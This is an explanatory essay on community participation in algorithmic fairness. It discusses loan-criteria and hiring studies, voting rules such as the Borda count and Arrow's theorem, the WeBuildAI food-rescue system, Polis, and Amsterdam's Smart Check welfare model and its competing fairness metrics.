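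Participants reviewed the criteria that researchers helped them write, and they averaged 89 out of 100 on a test of the concepts. Still, a person can agree to a formula without noticing what it leaves out. It would help to show participants a few invented applicants, including one who falls just outside the rule, and ask whether the results are what they wanted.

### When a criterion misses its aim

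Banning a feature is the simplest fairness criterion, but it can easily fail to achieve what people want. Suppose a bank removes gender from its model because applicants asked it to. The new model approves all full-time workers and rejects all part-time workers. If 60 of 100 female applicants and 20 of 100 male applicants work part-time, the bank approves 40% of the women and 80% of the men.

The model passes a test that only checks whether it uses gender. It also passes a simple test of counterfactual fairness, because changing "female" to "male" on an application has no effect. Part-time work acts as a proxy for gender, much as a postcode can be a proxy for race.

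One participant in Luo and colleagues' study began by saying that for two identical people "there shouldn't be any prediction difference if it's just based on gender". Her final criterion also required that women and men get good ratings at the same rate, which this model clearly fails to do.

Whether the model meets equal opportunity depends on which applicants would repay. If 90% of applicants would repay, regardless of their hours, then 36 of the 90 women who would repay get loans, compared with 72 of the 90 men, and the model fails. If no part-time worker would repay, then everyone who would repay gets a loan, and the model passes.

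The applicant who asked the bank to ignore gender may have wanted only the same rules for everyone, which she got. But she may have assumed that removing gender would give women a better chance. The bank could find out by showing her the two approval rates and asking whether she still thinks the model is fair. Telling her only that the model passes her own test wouldn't help. Four of Luo and colleagues' 18 participants wrote only procedural criteria, so this check would have been especially useful for them.

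Ferrara describes a way to look for hidden proxies. An auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's gender from those contributions alone. In the bank's case, the second model would predict that part-time workers are women and full-time workers are men. It would be right about 60 women and 80 men, or 70% of applicants, compared with 50% for random guesses. This better-than-random accuracy shows that the bank's model treats women and men differently.

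The test also works when the approval rates are equal, since a model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another so that the effects cancel out. But a strict version of the test would flag almost any feature that differs between women and men on average, including income. People would still have to say which of these differences a lender may take into account.

### Would a lender use the criteria?

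Luo and colleagues didn't test whether a lender would adopt any of the 47 criteria. Some of the criteria resemble what American lenders already do, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Lenders often put features with a clear connection to credit on a green list, those that need more analysis on a yellow list, and those that are off limits on a red list. A participant who wants to ban telephone numbers is in effect asking the lender to move them to the red list.

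Lenders also check whether a feature is a proxy for a characteristic the law protects. In the example above, the correlation between part-time work and being a woman is about 0.41, and a lender would have to decide whether that is high enough to matter. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set prices, lenders also look for disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another.

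Black and colleagues found that lenders did this work mainly because of visits from regulators' examiners. Few therefore seem likely to add customers' criteria voluntarily, especially criteria about groups that the law doesn't protect, such as unskilled workers. The legal pressure has also weakened. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for disparate impact from its main regulation on equal credit, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law prohibits disparate impact. A lender could now accept a ban on using gender more readily than a limit on the gap between women's and men's approval rates.

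### What people with more at stake asked for

Luo and colleagues' participants could plausibly apply for a loan one day, but this model's ratings had no consequences for them. Some participants in Kaya and Bogers' (2025) *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* were closer to a system in real use. Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal, uses an algorithm to suggest candidates to its recruiters from more than 160,000 CVs. The researchers, one of whom works for the company, interviewed nine job seekers, ten recruiters, 16 other employees and five representatives of client companies.

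The researchers first asked what fairness in hiring meant, to avoid influencing the answers with their own definition. Later they asked how someone could check whether a list of 20 recommended candidates was fair. Most people started with qualifications and said that equally qualified candidates should have equal chances. One job seeker wanted the list to reflect the pool of qualified people, so that if five of 25 were women, about one in five of those contacted should be a woman. Only one of the nine fully supported equal quotas.

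People disagreed even about what "qualified" means. One employee thought that fitting in with a company's culture should count as a qualification, while some job seekers wanted recruiters to ignore personality altogether. An algorithm that gives equally qualified people equal chances could therefore recommend different candidates depending on which definition it uses.

Three job seekers also wanted feedback from employers. One of them said fairness included getting "a decent reject", with an explanation of why he hadn't got the job. Kaya and Bogers combined the interviewees' views into a definition under which qualified candidates have the same probability of being seen by recruiters, being contacted or applying, whatever their age, gender or other sensitive characteristics. The definition is useful for testing recommendations, but it leaves out the explanation, so Jobindex could satisfy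 it even if rejected candidates heard nothing.

Nine people can't represent all Danish job seekers, and these nine had volunteered to talk about discrimination. Of the 246 people who answered the initial survey, 74 said they had been treated unfairly while looking for work, and they most often suspected their age was the reason. Still, an employer can act on the request for a decent rejection without changing the algorithm.

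The open questions in *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (Savage, Nava and colleagues, 2026) drew answers even further from metrics. Parole is supervised release from prison, and American agencies often use software to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. The researchers, one of whom had spent more than 25 years in prison, mailed a paper survey to 31 people who had been through the parole process, asking what help they had needed and what technology they would want.

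Participants wanted tools to help prisoners prepare for parole hearings. Some had struggled with psychological terms the board expected them to use, and wanted software to explain these in ways that made sense in their own culture. They also wanted to keep a record of the constructive things they had done in prison, so the board could see how they had changed. Others hoped technology could take some of the work off their families.

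None of these requests is a criterion for a risk score. The participants may still have had views on how a score should work, since Savage and colleagues asked mainly about preparing for parole. But a parole board that asked them only to choose a fairness metric would not have learned that they needed help understanding the board's questions.

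## What if members of a community disagree?

People often contradict one another when they say what they want from a system. In Luo and colleagues' study, a 19-year-old wanted age to make no difference to a loan, while another participant wanted special protection for applicants under 25 and over 65, and a bank can't do both with one model.

A community can reach a decision by aggregation, which combines members' preferences using a rule such as a vote, or by deliberation, the exchange of reasons that deliberative democrats favour. It can also discuss the question before voting, which may reduce the disagreement in a way that a vote alone does not.

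### Counting votes

Suppose 100 residents must choose what to do with a site by a river. Option A is a heavily polluting factory, B is a smaller and cleaner one, and C is no factory. The 55 residents who live some distance away rank A over B over C. The 45 who live beside the site rank B over C over A.

A has the majority of first choices. The Borda count, an older alternative to simple voting, uses each voter's whole ranking. With three options, a first choice gets two points, a second choice gets one and a last choice gets none.

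| Option | First choices | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

B wins by 145 points to 110. A simple majority vote would choose A, the outcome Bondi and colleagues warn about in their factory example. The Borda count helps the neighbours because everyone else has a second choice they find acceptable.

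The rule does not reliably protect the neighbours, though. If only 20 of the 100 residents lived beside the site, A would win by 160 points to 120. In this example B wins only when more than a third of the residents are neighbours, and the people who live next to a factory are usually a small minority. The rule also treats every last-place ranking of A the same, whatever the reason for it. The result would be the same if the 45 lived miles away and merely disliked the look of the building.

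The result also depends on which options are listed. Without C, which nobody ranked first, the Borda count is a majority vote and A wins by 55 to 45. Voters can exploit C's presence on the list. If 36 of A's 55 supporters pretended to like B least, A would win by 110 points to 109.

The town could give the neighbours extra votes. With 20 neighbours, B wins if each has more than two votes, but somebody has to decide who counts as a neighbour and how many votes they get. The town could instead set a limit on pollution that no vote can override, which is closer to what Bondi and colleagues want.

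### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every voting rule of this kind has some such defect. If there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- The rule produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
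- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, since removing C changes the order of A and B. Majority votes on each pair of options satisfy the third condition but can break the first. If one resident ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no option beats both of the others.

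A rule can work in most cases without contradicting Arrow's theorem. In the factory example, majority votes on pairs give a consistent ranking of A, B, C. The neighbours' complaint is that the majority is harming them, and that complaint does not depend on the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use more than rankings. A welfare function can add up how much each person gains or loses, but then somebody has to compare one resident's asthma with another's wages. If a researcher has only the residents' rankings, the theorem applies to any formula for combining them, just as it does in an election. Bondi and colleagues think that results like Arrow's need not prevent people from designing good systems in practice.

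### A vote on every delivery

A town can vote once on a factory, but it can't easily vote on each of the hundreds of decisions an algorithm may make in a day. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to give people a vote on every decision by modeling each person's preferences and using the models to cast the votes.

They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers with surplus food call the organisation, a dispatcher picks a recipient such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so needier places can get less food.

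Over a year, the researchers worked with three employees, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one volunteer. They recruited everyone except the employees through the organisation's email list. Only 15 of the 23 finished all the individual sessions, and all but one of the participants were white.

Each participant built a model in several steps. The researchers had chosen eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area, and the time since the recipient's last donation. Participants saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which one in each pair should get the food. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each factor.

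In a simplified example with two factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a volunteer's model might be:

score = 0.6 × poverty − 0.4 × travel time

A pantry with a poverty score of 0.8 and a travel score of 0.9 gets 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12. A second pantry, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2, gets 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so the model ranks it higher even though its area is less poor.

Next, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Finally, they compared the two models without knowing which was which, saw where the models' results differed, and chose the one that better represented their views. Ten of the 15 chose the model the program had learned, and five chose their own rules.

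Lee and colleagues found that the method used to record a preference could change it. When an employee judged pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave a lot of weight to travel time, but when she wrote rules, she favoured poorer areas. She found the model based on her rules appealing but chose the one learned from her judgments because it was more realistic. A man from a recipient organisation chose the model based on his rules, although it predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, so the researchers could not have used accuracy to decide which model should represent him.

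When a donation came in, every model ranked all the eligible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a weighted Borda count. A dispatcher then saw the top 12, along with the average rank each group gave them, and made the final choice. Most participants wanted a person to keep making that choice. A dispatcher might know, for example, that someone at a particular site bakes peach pies.

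### What changed, and what people thought of it

The researchers tested the system on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated over five months in 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Vote of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
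| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and slightly shortened the typical trip. Random selection spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but did not favour poorer areas.

These are large improvements, but the test can't show that they came from participation. The busy dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had called recently. A formula that one employee wrote in an afternoon might also have beaten them if it kept track of who had waited longest, so measuring what the vote added would require a comparison with such a formula. The simulation also assumed that the chosen recipient would accept the food. The researchers screened out sites that were closed or didn't take that type of donation, but a real pantry may be full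 or may not answer the phone.

All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it. Eight became more sympathetic to 412 Food Rescue, in some cases because they had found the decisions hard to make themselves. The staff, who had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, learned that the volunteers' models varied a great deal.

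One volunteer in her twenties came to trust the organisation less. She had given a lot of weight to poverty and access to food, and saw that the staff's models had not. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed, but she couldn't tell whether others had put as much thought into their models. Seven participants asked to see each group's first choice, which often wasn't among the top 12. This can easily happen with a Borda count, which favours options that many voters rank fairly high.

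The disagreements were mild. Every participant preferred to help areas with more poverty and worse access to food, and distance was among the top three factors in every group's average model. Participants differed mainly over how to balance these factors. Lee and colleagues accept that more polarised groups might need public discussion as well as a vote.

### Who sets the weights?

All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the participants' suggestions and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

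| Group | Models | Share with one vote per model | Share with the chosen weights | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

An employee's model therefore counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. These weights multiply a person's say in the decision, unlike welfare weights, which multiply a person's benefit. Participants favoured the staff because they ran the service and knew all of it. Even the donors gave donors little weight, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Participants could have taken control from the organisation but gave nearly half of it back, which suggests that some communities will want experts to have a large share of the decision.

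Kahng (2021), in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, notes that the stakeholders themselves chose these weights. This partly answers the charge that researchers imposed them. But the researchers still decided that there would be four groups, how many people to recruit for each, and that everyone's suggestion about the weights would count equally. Even when stakeholders vote on the weights, someone outside the vote has to decide how much each person's vote counts.

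The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explained that these people usually didn't know where their food came from, so they couldn't easily judge how the service should work, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations were supposed to represent them. One of those staff members worked at an animal shelter, so the shelter had about three votes in 100, while a family that relied on a food pantry had none. Lee and colleagues wanted to include the people who eat the food in later work, as did Kahng.

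Researchers can limit their own influence by running the vote with several sets of weights and publishing the results. If equal votes and the chosen weights nearly always select the same pantry, nobody needs to argue about the weights. Otherwise, the organisation can see which deliveries depend on the weights and ask people about those.

### When the voters are predictions

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) provided the theory behind this system. In virtual democracy, researchers collect people's choices in sample cases, train a model of each person, and let the models vote on new cases. The idea came from work on self-driving cars with 1.3 million voters. A car has no time to run that many models in an emergency, so those researchers combined them into one. A food-rescue service has few voters and can wait a few seconds, so it can run every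 model.

The models make mistakes. Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy on pairs of recipients at about 90%, but the learned models averaged 83% in Lee and colleagues' final test, with 14 participants. Because of these errors, virtual democracy should use a voting rule that gives much the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

Kahng and colleagues assumed that a predicted ranking becomes less likely with every pair it puts in the wrong order. Its probability is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of misordered pairs and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more accurate models. With three recipients and φ = 0.5, a model gets the whole ranking right 38% of the time and exactly backwards 5% of the time.

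They proved that the Borda count is robust to such errors. If one recipient's average score is far enough above another's, the chance that errors reverse their order is at most ε^*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. The gap needed depends on how accurate the models are and how small ε has to be. If the gap is wide enough for ε to be 0.5, the chance with 20 voters is below one in a million.

Many other voting rules rank every pair of options the way the majority does, whenever those majority preferences don't form a cycle. Kahng and colleagues proved that none of these rules has the same protection against errors. They constructed an election with clear margins in which errors would still probably reverse the order of two options.

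This is a good technical reason to use the Borda count, but the choice has political effects. In the factory example, B wins under the Borda count and A wins under every rule in the other family, even if the predictions are perfect. Residents might reasonably care more about that difference than about prediction errors. Participants in Pittsburgh heard how the Borda count works, and several called it democratic, but three said they had trouble thinking of an alternative.

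The proof also assumes that the errors in one person's model are unrelated to those in another's. Kahng found that several participants liked medium-sized organisations best because a carload of food suited groups of that size. A linear model can't represent this preference because it can only favour larger or smaller organisations, and adding voters doesn't cancel out an error that many models share. The researchers tried more flexible models, but these did worse because each person had answered too few questions.

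### What happened to the system

Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system, and Kahng repeated the plan in 2021. Dispatchers now have a simpler tool. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the platform that 412 Food Rescue and its partners use has a feature called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee and Jonathan Lynn. It removes sites that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the others higher if they are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention personal models or voting.

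The tool kept some of what participants wanted, including a person who makes the final choice. Everyone in the 2019 study had also wanted needier areas to come first, but the tool leaves out data on food insecurity. Judging by the published explanation, that priority was dropped because the tool had to serve many cities and reliable local figures don't exist for all of them, not because anyone objected to it.

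The simpler tool may still have done good. Food Rescue Hero reported in 2024 that organisations that had received little were getting more. Ridge writes in *People Over Algorithms* that sites in the lowest quarter have doubled their number of deliveries since the launch. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, since a site that has had a few unusually bad months is likely to do better in the next few. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the rise would have happened without the tool.

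Researchers still use the original version in teaching. For example, the Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026) presents it alongside the 2019 results on past donations.

### Talking instead of counting

Voters can only choose among the options on the ballot. In a discussion, someone who wants the factory for its jobs may learn that the neighbours would accept it with a filter, which gives the town an option nobody had listed. Bondi and colleagues hope that discussion will reveal an "overlapping consensus", a core of decisions that people with different values can all reasonably accept. A moderator might ask participants to tell stories, act out a proposed design or describe an ideal outcome, so that people who don't know engineering terms can contribute.

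Meetings like this work best with small groups. Polis, an online platform, is designed to do something similar with thousands of people. Participants write short statements and mark other people's statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to one another, so they have few chances to trade insults. The software then sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups and looks for statements that are popular in every group.

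One way to score a statement is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose all 55 distant residents and nine of the 45 neighbours agree with one statement, while 33 of the 55 and 27 of the 45 agree with another. The first has more supporters, 64 to 60, but it scores 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 and the second scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the second ranks higher. As with the Borda count, a designer has chosen a formula that favours broad support over a large majority.

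The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a process that volunteers and officials in Taiwan set up to discuss new laws. In 2015 it was used to discuss how to regulate Uber. People voted on statements online, and representatives of the company, taxi drivers and the government then went over the results at a public meeting. The government later drew on the points of agreement in its rules, though it was not required to.

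Bondi and colleagues offer vTaiwan as a working example of deliberation, but it doesn't establish that people changed their minds, because Polis can find agreement that already existed. Polis can also make agreement look deeper than it is. Nearly everyone will agree that the river should be clean and the town should have jobs, but that doesn't settle the factory dispute. And if 20 neighbours take part among 2,000 residents, the software may put them in a larger group whose other members don't mind the pollution. However, a published map of the opinion groups shows a division that a single percentage would hide.

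Language models could do some of the drafting. Procaccia describes generative social choice, in which a model predicts how satisfied each participant would be with a statement and writes new statements to satisfy a required number of people in a group. Whoever draws up the options would have less control, but participants would depend on the model to correctly interpret what they had said.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) provides better evidence on discussion itself. In Montréal, 28 residents gave interviews, then rated and ranked pictures of streets, with discussions in small groups. Discussion increased agreement on some criteria but did not remove the disagreement. In this study and another with 12 participants, people agreed more about qualities they could see in a picture than about social ones, such as whether a street was inclusive. Both samples are small, and people may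 move toward the group's view because they have heard a good argument or because they are tired of disagreeing with everyone else. Asking them again in private a few weeks later would help show which.

Mushkani also worked for two years with 30 community organisations to adapt an image generator to local ideas of good public space. When residents compared its pictures with those of the original model, they preferred the adapted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and had no preference 1,100 times. A developer could truthfully report that the adapted model won 70% of the comparisons in which residents had a preference, but it won only a third of the total.

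Mushkani thinks cities should keep those neutral answers as information, and proposes that they log disagreement alongside their decisions. For the factory, such a log might record that all 45 neighbours still ranked A last after the discussion. The council could still build A, but it could not claim that the community had agreed.

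## What happened when Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients?

Amsterdam named its welfare algorithm Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch). The city began designing it in 2019 and first presented the plan to benefit recipients in autumn 2021, about a year and a half before the live test.

Caseworkers were already screening every application and sending suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based partly on Lighthouse Reports' audit of the model. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said this could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people".

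The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening and flag fewer people with greater accuracy. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Officials also had a recent national scandal in mind. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child-care benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, faced false accusations. The government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to particular facts. The city also consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

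### The council's advice

In March 2022, the Participation Council did not approve of the algorithm and formally advised Amsterdam to stop, though in the city's own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the council provided "valuable input" on its design and use. The council advised the city on work and income, and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups.

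By then city staff had explained the purpose of the model, the data it used and the first tests for bias, and had answered questions at three meetings. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council concluded that Smart Check would harm citizens' fundamental rights without adding much of value. It had three main concerns:

- Some variables were discriminatory. The model treated year of birth, for example, as a sign of risk.
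- It was disproportionate to process personal data in this way to find a small percentage of irregular applications.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

In its letter the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. The city's own figures suggest something similar. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports, and if more than half of the investigations found nothing, they turned up problems in at most 3.5% of cases. (Caseworkers may have missed others, and many problems are not fraud.)

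The city thought proportionality counted in favour of Smart Check. It argued in its Algorithm Register entry that a model better than its staff at spotting problems would lead to fewer needless investigations. The city was comparing the model with caseworkers, while the council seems to have compared it with not profiling applicants at all. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a more accurate model would strengthen the city's argument much more than it would answer the council's.

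The city couldn't learn from the council's 15 members how many recipients agreed with them. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were on welfare at the end of 2024. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for recipients since the 1970s, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that "everyone was against it", but she was talking about the council. Surveys of American and British claimants found them a little warier of AI than other people on average, but far from unanimous. Smart Check would also have screened first-time applicants, who had no obvious representative on the council. The council's arguments could be right even if few recipients shared them.

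### Different variables, same purpose

The city removed age from the model, cut the number of variables and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, then continued with the project.

These changes addressed the council's first concern and perhaps part of the second, but not its objection to the model's purpose. A model with 15 harmless variables would still score every applicant to find the few applications with something wrong, which the council had said was not worth doing.

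The council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that its members would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefit system and they feared another scandal. He may be right, in which case the meetings could change only the details of the plan, whatever the members thought of the plan itself.

Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems. Benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, recipients had to document every change that might affect their payments, and they felt the city distrusted them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Recipients might well have welcomed that, although it would also have processed personal data.

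The city made some progress on transparency. It listed Smart Check in the public register in spring 2023 and gave journalists the code. Democratic control was weaker. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that members were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### What the city meant by fairness

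The city decided that Smart Check would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group. Lighthouse Reports calls this measure the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, including those whose applications did need investigating. The city chose it because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted that harm to fall equally on every group.

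The city also considered the false discovery rate, which is the share of a model's flags that are wrong. If this rate is equal across groups, a flag is equally reliable whichever group the applicant belongs to. The city decided against it because, in its view, the rate measures how efficiently a model predicts and neglects the wider effect on vulnerable groups.

General guidance in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) supports this choice. Its decision tree for picking a metric distinguishes systems that could hurt the people they select from systems meant to help them. Developers of a fraud model, which could hurt people, should look at wrongful selections. They then choose whether they care most about everyone in a group, the people selected, or the people whom the system should have left alone. Choosing everyone leads to the city's measure. This measure is also practical,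 because an office needs to know only how many people it screened and how many it wrongly flagged, not how many problems it missed.

But the same tree also includes a question about whether developers trust their labels, and it recommends counterfactual fairness if they don't. Amsterdam admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so it had some reason to stop following the tree at that point.

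The handbook advises developers to work with stakeholders to define fairness and decide how large a gap to tolerate. The city published this advice in May 2022, two months after the council asked it to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam lists concerns in which the council members objected to what the model used, as many of the loan-study participants did when they wrote their own criteria. The list does not include how wrongful flags should be distributed across groups.

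### Four metrics for one model

Before the pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

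Lighthouse Reports calculated four metrics for this model.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people whose applications needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

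The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of these metrics and worse for Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate. Among people whose applications were in order, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch, so non-Dutch applicants can fairly complain that they are more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among flagged applicants, 40% of the Dutch had done nothing wrong, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch, so Dutch applicants who are investigated can complain that flags against Dutch applicants are less reliable.

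Both complaints are correct because the groups had different shares of problem applications in the data. Call that share *p*. Two formulas connect the metrics:

- share wrongly flagged = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate
- share wrongly flagged = share flagged × false discovery rate

With the figures in the table, the first formula gives a *p* of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. (Both are far above the few per cent in which caseworkers found problems, so these cases can hardly have been a cross-section of ordinary applications.)

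If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, the model would have been fair by the city's definition. But only about 40% of the non-Dutch applications were in order, and all the wrongly flagged applicants would have come from that 40%. A non-Dutch applicant who had made no mistake would therefore have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

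The gap between the false discovery rates would probably have widened too. If the model had still found as many real problems, the rate for non-Dutch applicants would have fallen from 33% to 28%, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants.

The first formula also shows that if *p* differs between two groups, they cannot have both the same share wrongly flagged and the same false positive rate, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. The second formula shows that they can have the same share wrongly flagged and the same false discovery rate only if the city flags both groups equally often. The city would then find a smaller fraction of the problems in the group where they are more common. If *p* is the same for both groups, the groups can be equal on all four metrics.

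A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports is not quite right to make the stronger claim that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A perfect model would wrongly flag nobody in either group, and only the overall shares flagged would differ. The calculation also depends on the city's labels. If they were biased against non-Dutch applicants, every row of the table except the first would be wrong.

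### Correcting for nationality

The city tried to fix the model by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If developers count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, and adjust the remaining cases in each group in the opposite direction, half of each group appears to need investigating. The model did not use nationality as a variable, so reweighting had to work indirectly, by weakening the link between the risk score and facts that tend to go with nationality.

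The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, nearly closing the gap the city had targeted. Internal tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning said the team could continue "because it was fair".

On other measures it was less fair than before. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. A spokesperson later confirmed that the city had not looked at parents. A council member who had spent decades working with women on welfare might have thought to ask about them, but the council had stopped taking part by then.

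De Zwart warned the city that a model can appear fair to migrants as a whole and still be biased against some of them. For example, it can wrongly flag 10% of migrants and 10% of everyone else, yet wrongly flag 15% of migrant women and 5% of migrant men. The city could check migrant women next, but there would always be a smaller group to check, such as migrant women in certain postcodes, and biases are hard to detect in groups with few people.

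### Two accounts of the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. Sources differ on whether the pilot lasted from April to August (Openresearch.amsterdam), April to July (the Algorithm Register) or June to August (Lighthouse Reports).

The accounts of Smart Check's performance differ more seriously. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would uncover a problem barely changed. The two accounts cannot both be right about the same comparison. If investigations rise from 100 to 120 and 45% still find a problem, false positives rise from 55 to 66.

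Outsiders can check Lighthouse Reports' version more easily, because it published its code and aggregate figures, while the city's account gives no numbers. But Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run the tests, since privacy law kept it from seeing individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. It is also unclear what the city could compare the model with, because Lighthouse Reports writes that Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center's article describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications.

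The extra investigations probably happened because more than half of the training cases had needed investigating. This made the model's scores too high for ordinary applicants, so a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many of them. The city could have raised the threshold.

The bias was harder to explain because it had changed direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city called its analysis of bias inconclusive, which may have been fair. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, and chance could easily produce that gap. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be about 195 and 160, which would be harder to attribute to chance.

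### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended that the city end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to autumn 2024.) De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to test and refine the model.

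Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check and notes that city councillors shared the Participation Council's concerns. The Participation Council's warning about discrimination may have made politicians quicker to stop once the pilot results came in. But the city continued for 20 months after receiving the advice, and said it stopped because it could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Groot Wassink also said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for a pilot with enormous bias. If the results had shown no bias, the city would probably have continued, even though the Participation Council would have objected just as strongly to Smart Check's purpose.

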